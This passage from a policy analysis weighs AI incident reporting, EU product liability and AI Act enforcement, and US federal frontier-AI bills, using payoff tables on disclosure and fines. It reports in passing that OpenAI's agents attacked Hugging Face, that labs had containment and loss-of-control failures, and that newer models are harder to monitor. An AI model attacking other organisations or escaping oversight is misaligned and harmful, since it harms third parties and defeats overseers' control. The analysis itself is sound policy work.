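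Californians cannot check whether anyone has filed an incident report with the state, because such reports are exempt from its public records law and the first anonymised totals are not due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The secrecy protects sensitive details, but it also prevents people outside the government from telling whether there were no incidents in a given year or whether they simply went unreported.

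### What the incidents cost the developers

The reporting duties themselves have had few legal consequences for developers so far. California's suit against OpenAI appears to rest on older laws. In Europe, the Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, after the last of the five incidents. On August 29 it used them to send the first binding requests for information, some of which concerned model security and outside evaluation (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

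In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the AI Office had gone further and was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

Publicity had quicker political effects. The California hearing took place less than three weeks after OpenAI admitted its role. In September Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). His administration recommended broader reporting in November (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)), and Democrats in Congress have added the disclosure of safety incidents to their oversight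 agenda. But members of Congress who demanded key records from OpenAI got little, which suggests that publicity is weak without a legal power to back it.

OpenAI lost time, which matters most in a race, through its own decisions. It shut down the internal model, restricted researchers' access to it and tightened controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity". The model was a prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release, so shutting it down did not remove a product from its plans. Where developers paused training or gave up releases, the reporting laws had not required it, because a duty to report does not oblige anyone to stop.

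These decisions were linked to publicity. OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks without responding nearly so strongly, and it changed course after its agents had harmed another company and drawn wide public attention. The severity of the attack could explain the change as well as the attention could. In either case, a developer with similar warning signs but no public victim would have felt less pressure to slow down.

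### The price of disclosing first

Suppose that two developers have each had a similar incident that no outsider knows about. A developer that discloses alone loses $1 billion through investigations and departing customers, and its silent rival gains $0.5 billion from those customers. If both disclose, each loses only $0.4 billion, because customers have no apparently safer developer to move to. A silent developer has a 25% chance that the story comes out anyway. That would cost it $1.5 billion, since it would also look dishonest, so the expected cost is $0.375 billion. These invented figures give the following payoffs, in billions of dollars:

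| | Rival discloses | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm discloses** | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| **Firm stays silent** | +0.125 | −0.375 |

Silence is each firm's dominant strategy. The firms also do slightly better if both stay silent than if both disclose, so they have no reason to agree to disclose. The payoff table leaves out the people who would benefit from disclosure, so the duty to disclose has to come from outside the firms.

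A fine of $1 million barely changes these payoffs. The European maximum of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a developer with $50 billion in revenue, but even that would not make disclosure the better choice if the chance of exposure were only 25%. The payoff from silence would fall to −0.25 if the rival discloses and −0.75 if it stays silent, which is still better than the −0.4 and −1.0 from disclosure. If auditors, whistleblowers and victims raised the chance of exposure to 50%, the payoffs from silence would fall to −1.0 and −1.5, and disclosure would become the dominant strategy. Each developer would then lose 0.4 by disclosing instead of 1.0, because its rival would disclose too.

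The events of 2026 partly fit this pattern. In late July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that other developers' silence did not mean they had none. Google later confirmed an incident from May, and Meta disclosed some of its own. In the meantime, OpenAI and Anthropic received most of the scrutiny.

OpenAI's disclosure is a poor example of voluntary disclosure, however, because Hugging Face had already announced the breach and was examining the evidence, so OpenAI could hardly have expected its role to stay secret. Anthropic's disclosure looks more voluntary, though it came nine days after OpenAI's, when reporters were already asking about other developers. Disclosing first had documented regulatory drawbacks, but any commercial harm is still a guess, because there is no good evidence that either company lost customers to a rival that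 stayed silent.

OpenAI's change of position is more informative. Its leaders opposed SB 1047, but after the attack they publicly called for a stronger SB 53. They may have learned from the experience, but they also had a commercial reason. In the table, the payoff for a developer that has already disclosed rises from −1.0 to −0.4 if its rivals must disclose too.

Confidential reporting is another way to make honesty less damaging to a developer's business, and California and New York have both chosen it. A developer loses few customers over a report that only officials read. But customers, investors and rivals then cannot respond to it, and the mine study found that investors' attention was probably one reason disclosure worked.

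A regulator could keep most of both benefits by collecting reports confidentially and publishing them all on the same day each quarter, with security details removed, so that no developer would have to disclose first. Victims and the authorities able to stop further harm would still need to hear about incidents immediately. The published reports would be comparable only if every developer monitored its agents to a common standard.

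## The European Union's product liability law and AI Act

The European Union has adopted both remedies in separate laws. Its revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software. Its AI Act makes developers document their models and reduce the largest risks. The AI Act applies directly throughout the EU, but the directive works through national laws, which the 27 member states had until December 9, 2026 to pass.

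### Which products and losses the directive covers

In American courts, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and not a product. That defence would probably fail under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which counts software as a product whether people install it or use it online, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. But the directive does not count information as a product, so a developer might still argue that a chatbot's dangerous answer was information and not a fault in the software.

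Liability is strict, so a victim need only prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability for a defect by listing every possible danger in a warning. If it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often learn what a model can do only after releasing it.

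Victims can also sue a company that sells the system under its own brand or substantially modifies it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can sue its importer or EU representative. Mondaq's *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape* describes an order of fallback defendants that ends with the distributor, so that victims always have someone in Europe to sue. If a developer's model is a component of another company's app, both companies can be liable, which makes it harder for the developer to leave all the safety work to the app's maker.

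The directive exempts developers who publish free and open-source software outside any commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a commercial product, the company is liable instead. The exemption protects volunteers and researchers, but it leaves the original developer with no financial reason to make the software safer.

The directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for certain losses:

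| Harm from a defective AI system | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A user's death or physical injury | Yes |
| Psychological harm that a doctor has certified | Yes |
| Family photos deleted from a home computer | Yes, unless the owner can restore them for free |
| Savings lost in an unauthorised trade | No |
| Customer records deleted from a company's server | No |
| Discrimination or a breach of privacy, by itself | No |

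The rule on lost savings leaves a large gap for AI agents, which increasingly handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear any losses from its AI agent. The directive does not change that, but it abolishes the old caps on damages and the €500 threshold for property claims, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

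The directive would not have helped Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents attacked it, because Hugging Face is a company, it used its data for professional purposes, and the internal model mainly responsible was not on the market.

### A claim over an insulin app

Suppose a woman with diabetes uses an app whose AI model controls her insulin pump. One night the pump gives her ten times her usual dose, and she suffers brain damage. Her medical records prove the injury, but the app's maker says that she logged her dinner incorrectly or that the pump jammed.

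| Point in dispute | Without presumptions | With presumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Was the app defective? | She must prove that the app was unsafe, probably with an expert's analysis of the model. | The court presumes a defect if the company withholds evidence it must disclose, if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. |
| Did the defect cause the injury? | She must show that the defect, and not her own entry or the pump, caused the overdose. | The court presumes causation if the injury is typical of that defect. |
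| What if the technology makes proof excessively difficult? | She loses. | She has to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. |

She would first ask the court to order the company to hand over the app's logs. She needs enough evidence to make her claim plausible, and the court can order only what is necessary and proportionate. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* calls this a powerful incentive to cooperate. The presumption also partly solves the earlier problem that a careless developer can save billions by hiding evidence, because hiding it no longer helps the developer dispute the defect.

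If the logs show that the app ordered a tenfold dose after an ordinary dinner, the malfunction is obvious and the court presumes a defect. An insulin overdose typically causes this kind of injury, so the court presumes causation too. The company can rebut both presumptions, for instance with a log showing that she had entered 400 grams of carbohydrate instead of 40. Even then, she could argue that a safe app would have flagged the entry, because under the directive, manufacturers are expected to allow for foreseeable mistakes.

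A dose only 30% too high would be a harder case, because nothing would have obviously malfunctioned and her expert might be unable to explain why the model chose that dose. She could ask the court to find that proof is excessively difficult, and point to similar overdoses in other users to show that a defect was likely. The National Law Review quotes the directive's justification, which is that manufacturers "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person".

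Suppose these rules raise a typical claimant's chance of proving a defect from 50% to 80%, and of proving causation from 60% to 85%. Her chance of winning then rises from 30% to 68%. In the running example of a $500 billion accident, L would rise from 1.5 to 3.4, enough to make care the dominant strategy. But a large accident would also cause businesses heavy losses. If half of the $500 billion fell outside the directive and victims could not recover it any other way, L would be only 1.7, and cutting corners would still be dominant.

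### Late and uneven adoption

By June 2026 only Hungary had passed the necessary law, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ten other states had published drafts: Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia, Lithuania, Croatia, the Netherlands, Denmark, Poland and Sweden. The remaining 16 had done neither six months before the deadline, though more may have acted since.

EU countries often miss such deadlines. In September 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, sent formal notices to 18 countries that had not fully adopted certain electricity rules (The Brussels Times, *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*, 2026). A government has two months to answer such a notice. Until a country adopts a directive, a victim there generally cannot rely on it in a lawsuit against a private company and has only the older law.

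The older law also still governs products already on the market by the deadline. This matters less for AI than for cars or refrigerators, because developers replace their models quickly and a substantial update can bring an older product under the new rules. Member states cannot make their rules stricter or more lenient than the directive, but Jones Day found that they already interpret it differently in their drafts.

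### The AI Liability Directive

In 2017 the European Parliament warned that ordinary liability rules did not suit robots that learn and act unpredictably. In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for some of the claims that product liability leaves out. It would have made claims based on fault, such as negligence, easier to prove under national law.

Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system. If a victim proved that a company had broken a duty of care, the court could also have presumed that the breach led to the system's harmful output. A rejected job applicant, for example, might have proved that the developer of a hiring tool failed to check its training data for bias. She would not then have had to prove how the bad data led the model to reject her.

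The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, reports that it formally withdrew the text in the second half of the year, and links the decision to worries about over-regulation and the American turn towards deregulation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

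Members of the Parliament still disagree about the decision. In a debate in October 2026, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called it "a big mistake", and Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, urged the Commission to stop abandoning rules to please President Trump. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on loosening the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

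Kokalari's argument is reasonable if the only purpose of liability is to make developers careful, since fines can do that too. But the AI Act gives victims no right to damages, so for them it cannot replace the withdrawn directive. It also leaves enforcement to officials, whereas liability law lets any victim with a good case sue.

National laws therefore still govern claims for lost money, discrimination, most harm to businesses, and harm from systems that were never on the market. These laws can differ sharply. French law generally allows a business to recover money it lost through a developer's carelessness, while German negligence law usually requires damage to a person or property first. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, discussed how hard it is to assign responsibility when several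 companies contribute to one system.

The agent attacks have strengthened the case for a new proposal. Van Sparrentak wants a liability law that covers testing and development. Stanciuc reports that even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. But the old proposal would have done less than its supporters imply, because victims would still have had to prove carelessness.

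### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also report serious incidents and address "systemic risks", which include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

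The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. It sets no minimum revenue, so it can cover a well-funded start-up that California exempts from most of SB 53. It also requires developers to reduce the risks they find, so a developer that kept a weak promise could comply with SB 53 and still break European law.

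Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The legal duties still apply to Meta, but it has to demonstrate compliance in its own way, which makes its safety work harder to compare with its rivals'.

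These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. Few developers will gain much from that extension, since a model that old is no longer competitive.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has sole authority over general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's sale. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that these powers apply wherever the provider is based, and that refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine.

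The office began by requesting information from companies. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to August 24, five days earlier than Mondaq does. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on August 26 that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Some of these companies had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

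Constantin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their agents' attacks, but that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December, the Commission did not appear to have fined any developer under these rules or ordered one to withdraw a model.

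The attacks are an awkward first case because the models were under test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On this reading, a developer with a badly secured test environment risks a fine only if a model escapes. If the chance of that is one in ten, the expected fine is only €150 million, even if the developer is certain to be fined €1.5 billion after an escape. The Commission would do better to penalise the poor security itself, but a court might hold that the Act does not cover it.

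### A percentage fine against a fixed one

A fixed fine deters a company less as its revenue grows, while a percentage fine rises with revenue. The table shows how long a company takes to earn the amount of each fine.

| Yearly revenue | Maximum fine under the AI Act | Time to earn that maximum | Time to earn a fixed €15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | 55 days | 55 days |
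| €500 million | €15 million | 11 days | 11 days |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | 11 days | 2.6 hours |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | 11 days | 26 minutes |

The €15 million minimum matters for companies with less than €500 million in revenue. Without it, a start-up with a powerful model but almost no sales could be fined very little.

The percentage fine deters larger companies much more than a fixed €15 million would, but it may still be too small. In the payoff table, a firm gains $2 billion (treated here as €2 billion) by cutting corners against a careful rival. A developer with €50 billion in revenue would therefore profit from cutting corners even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine of €1.5 billion. A company with €300 billion in revenue, most of it from other businesses, would be deterred by a 25% chance of paying €9 billion, because its expected fine would be €2.25 billion.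 The fine thus puts the most pressure on large, diversified companies, whose share prices may barely react to bad news about one AI model.

These figures are maximums, and the Commission often imposes much smaller fines. Soares mentions the Commission's €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The fine was well under 1% of the yearly revenue of Google's parent company.

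### Whether the European market binds foreign developers

Losing access to Europe could cost a developer more than a fine. If a developer with €50 billion in annual revenue earned a fifth of it in the EU, a ban would cost it about €830 million a month in sales, which would exceed the maximum fine within two months. Most of the leading American developers have signed the code and some have answered the AI Office's questions, which suggests that they want to keep that access. These actions are weak evidence of greater care, though, because they take little effort.

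A developer can also release a model in the United States first and bring it to Europe once the safety work is complete. It would keep most of the advantage of beating its American rivals and lose only some European sales. Access to the European market therefore has the most influence on precautions that a developer cannot postpone, such as those it takes while training a model. Few companies would train a separate model for Europe, so a safeguard built in for European regulators would probably protect Americans too.

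The strength of a threatened ban depends on the Commission's willingness to carry it out. Removing an American model would hurt the European businesses that rely on it, and they would presumably complain. The United States might also retaliate. After the Google fine, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

### Delays and staffing

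Legislators have postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the postponement does not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. But it temporarily weakens the Product Liability Directive, under which courts presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule. Until the high-risk rules apply, victims cannot use a breach of them to trigger that presumption.

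The AI Office is small for its task. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The office has since announced 38 more staff (Financial Express, *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*). The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

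The shortage may be less serious than these figures suggest. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the Hugging Face attack, or 18 working days in total. Forty people each working 220 days a year have 8,800 working days, enough for hundreds of such reviews. Even if other duties took up most of their time, they could examine every leading developer several times a year. The OpenAI review was possible because the researchers had access to the company's internal records. The AI Office can now demand such access, but its published enforcement so far consists of written questions, which let the developer choose what to look for in its own files.

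## The fight in Washington over binding AI rules

Congress has not passed a law comparable to the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53, although some leading American developers have asked for federal rules. OpenAI, for example, published a plan for a federal framework in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines that plan provision by provision. Much of the argument in Washington has been about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A federal law could extend strong duties to the whole country, or it could replace some states' existing duties with weaker ones.

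### Why developers may block a rule they would gain from

In the payoff table, each firm earns 6 if both are careful and 3 if neither is, so both should welcome a law that makes them careful. But each firm will prefer the version of the law that costs its rival more. Suppose one version requires outside audits, which the first firm already pays for, and another requires expensive security, which the second firm already has. Each version leaves the favoured firm with 5.5 and the other with 4.5.

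Either version is better for both firms than no law. But a firm will fight the version it likes less if it thinks that doing so has more than a 60% chance of getting it the version it prefers, rather than no law (0.6 × 5.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.5). If both firms put their own chances at 70%, both will fight, and they may end up with no law.

A firm that is ahead may not want the race to end. It might earn 5 from a race in which both firms cut corners, while its rival earns 1. A strict law that gave each firm 4.5 would raise their combined earnings from 6 to 9, but the leader would lose 0.5. If states had already passed such a law, the leader would gain from a weak national law that displaced it. If complying with the national law cost only 0.1, the leader would earn 4.9.

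State laws also affect what developers will accept from Congress. Once California, New York and Illinois have acted, a developer weighs a federal bill against three state laws and the prospect of more, rather than against no regulation, so it may agree to federal audits in exchange for preemption. If Congress displaced the state laws first, supporters of regulation would have little left to offer developers.

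### Attempts to stop the states without a new federal standard

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the Trump administration supported the moratorium and Anthropic lobbied against it. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states* quotes Dario Amodei objecting that, without a federal plan, the country would have neither state action nor a national policy "as a backstop". On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

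President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed that December, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as protection against inconsistent and costly state rules.

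An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has raised this objection to each of the administration's moves. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal law already overrides state AI laws that conflict with it. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to override them.

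The administration may be able to weaken state AI laws without winning in court. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 to protect people from discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department sued to stop it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed important safety and testing requirements. Colorado legislators had already postponed the original Act once, so the lawsuits may not have been the deciding reason for replacing it.

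In Utah, the White House used only a letter to oppose HB 286, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia that resembled SB 53. The bill would have required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. It would also have required child protection plans for popular chatbots. A House committee approved it without dissent.

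In a letter on February 12, 2026, the White House told the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, says Fiefia withdrew it, and both accounts could be true. The letter did him little harm with voters, who four months later gave him 69.5% of the vote in a Republican primary against a sitting state senator. He plans to bring the bill back.

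### The three-year freeze

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first serious attempt to combine preemption with federal duties. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act.

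The 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, from June 2026, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In exchange, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that this would have displaced a California law on training data, and that the sponsors described three states' frontier safety laws as "federalized".

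House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups objected too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Some conservatives also objected, including the Texas Republican Chip Roy, who called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause in court against a much wider range of state laws.

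That warning was reasonable, because a rule about how a chatbot interacts with children governs the model's use, but a developer may have to retrain the model to comply and could then argue that the state was regulating development. The three-year limit was also a smaller concession than it appears, because states could still have been unable to respond to several generations of models.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

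Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the draft's rules for frontier developers and drops most of the rest. It divides these developers into three tiers, measured over the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
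|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also pay for continuing assessment by a licensed organisation |

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), an essay from the Canary Institute, praises these tiers for closing a gap that let a well-funded start-up with no revenue escape regulation. The tiers close only part of that gap, because a company must meet both tests to count as a large developer. A start-up that spent $5 billion and earned nothing would have to report incidents but would not need a safety framework or an audit.

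The duty to report incidents is much broader than California's. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly have qualified. The reports would go confidentially to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, and state attorneys general could request them.

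The bill also addresses vague promises. Federal regulations would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and the licensed organisation would judge whether a very large developer's precautions were adequate, not just whether it had kept its promises. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* stresses this difference between the top two tiers. The licensed organisation would report at least every six months, well within the 13-month limit in Fudenberg and Koh's example.

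Its standard of adequacy is odd, however. Precautions would be good enough if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion accident has an expected cost of $5 billion, so it could pass with expected benefits of $6 billion, even if a cheap safeguard would remove most of the danger. A better test would be whether each further safeguard was worth its cost.

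The bill would also make licensed assessors immune from claims over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. They could lose their licences for bad work, but victims could not recover money from them for negligence. Developers get no such immunity, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill preserves generally applicable laws, which should include ordinary negligence law.

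### The power to stop a model

If a frontier model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with a new finding. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

One violation continuing through both periods would cost a firm at most $1.35 billion, less than the $2 billion it gains by cutting corners against a careful rival. The order would be a stronger deterrent than the fine, because a developer that could not release its model would lose the $8 billion from being first.

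The Secretary would have to know about the danger in time. A licensed assessor would have 72 hours to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that only about five companies would have to hire an assessor. The essay also fairly criticises the bill for giving the new office no budget. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year for federal AI oversight, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section*. The essay's criticism that the office would have no power to investigate is somewhat overstated, because the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer and see the unredacted results. For smaller developers, the office would depend mostly on what they chose to report.

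The bill also leaves out the June draft's whistleblower protections. An employee could tell the Under Secretary about a hidden incident, but the bill would not stop the employer from firing that person.

In return for these duties, Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets, though the word "new" could suggest that SB 53 would survive. The federal duty to publish a framework would begin a year after enactment at the earliest. If preemption began immediately, Californians could go a year without SB 53's protection or a federal replacement.

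### Anthropic's draft and the White House accord

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own bill, known as AEGIS. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would require developers to adopt safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Registered evaluators would periodically assess the developers. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result.

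To stop a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded control. No other federal agency could stop the model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

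Anthropic had a recent reason to want a judge involved. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that federal export controls had cut off access to two of the company's models for nearly three weeks in June. Judicial approval would protect a developer from a government that wanted to punish it for political reasons. But it would take time, and judges have less technical help than an agency. The FRONTIER Act compromises by letting the Secretary act first and letting the developer challenge the order quickly.

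Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Like the Act, the proposal would override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium, but that measure offered no federal duties in exchange, so the proposal is not a complete reversal. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington had agreed on them.

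The White House favoured a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord on "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press, the companies promised to police themselves. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it has no legal force.

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AEGIS draft | White House accord |
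|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Safety frameworks, model reports, confidential incident reports | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports to Commerce | No legal duty |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers | Periodic evaluation | External auditor |
| Who could stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Nobody |
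| State laws on disclosure and audits | Displaced | Displaced | Unaffected |
| Enforcement | Fines, court orders and, for defying a halt, criminal penalties | Binding if enacted | None |

A promise without a penalty leaves the payoffs from cutting corners at 8 and 3. The accord could still reassure rivals if its auditors were good and published their results. Earlier federal efforts give little reason to expect publication. In June Trump had ordered voluntary government reviews of frontier models, and three months later the rules for them were still secret. A review does little to reassure rivals who don't know what the reviewers check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release the rules.

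### A floor instead of a ceiling

On November 19, 2026, Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that would replace its preemption clause with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does and override weaker ones. The outline did not include full legislative text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

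Floor preemption prevents a weak national law from replacing stronger state ones. If Congress set a maximum fine of $1 million a day and a state set its own at $10 million, developers in that state could be fined up to $10 million a day. A leading developer would therefore no longer gain from a weak federal law. But it would also have less reason to support the bill, since it hoped to get a single national standard in return.

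Courts would have to decide which law was more protective, which would not always be obvious. A state might allow 15 days to report an incident but cover many more kinds of incident than a federal law with a 72-hour deadline. If a court compared the laws as a whole, either might count as more protective. If it compared them provision by provision, the state's broad definition and the federal deadline could both apply, which would protect the public best but give developers two rules to follow.

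The change in the bill followed midterm elections that gave Democrats majorities in both houses. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Those majorities take office in January 2027, when unfinished bills from the old Congress expire, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act.

Democrats can now block preemption, but they cannot easily pass a strong law. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat. Keith reported that at a debate in December, Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and EPIC's director did not expect one.

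The new Democratic majorities can act sooner through investigations, because their committees can use subpoenas to compel disclosure without a new statute. How useful those subpoenas are will depend partly on who runs the investigations. Some incoming committee leaders, seeking to protect their own authority, were already lobbying against a special AI panel.

State governments may move even faster. Democrats won full control of six more states and gained the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Those offices would matter if the states copied the existing frontier AI laws, which rely on the attorney general to seek fines.

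### What money and access bought

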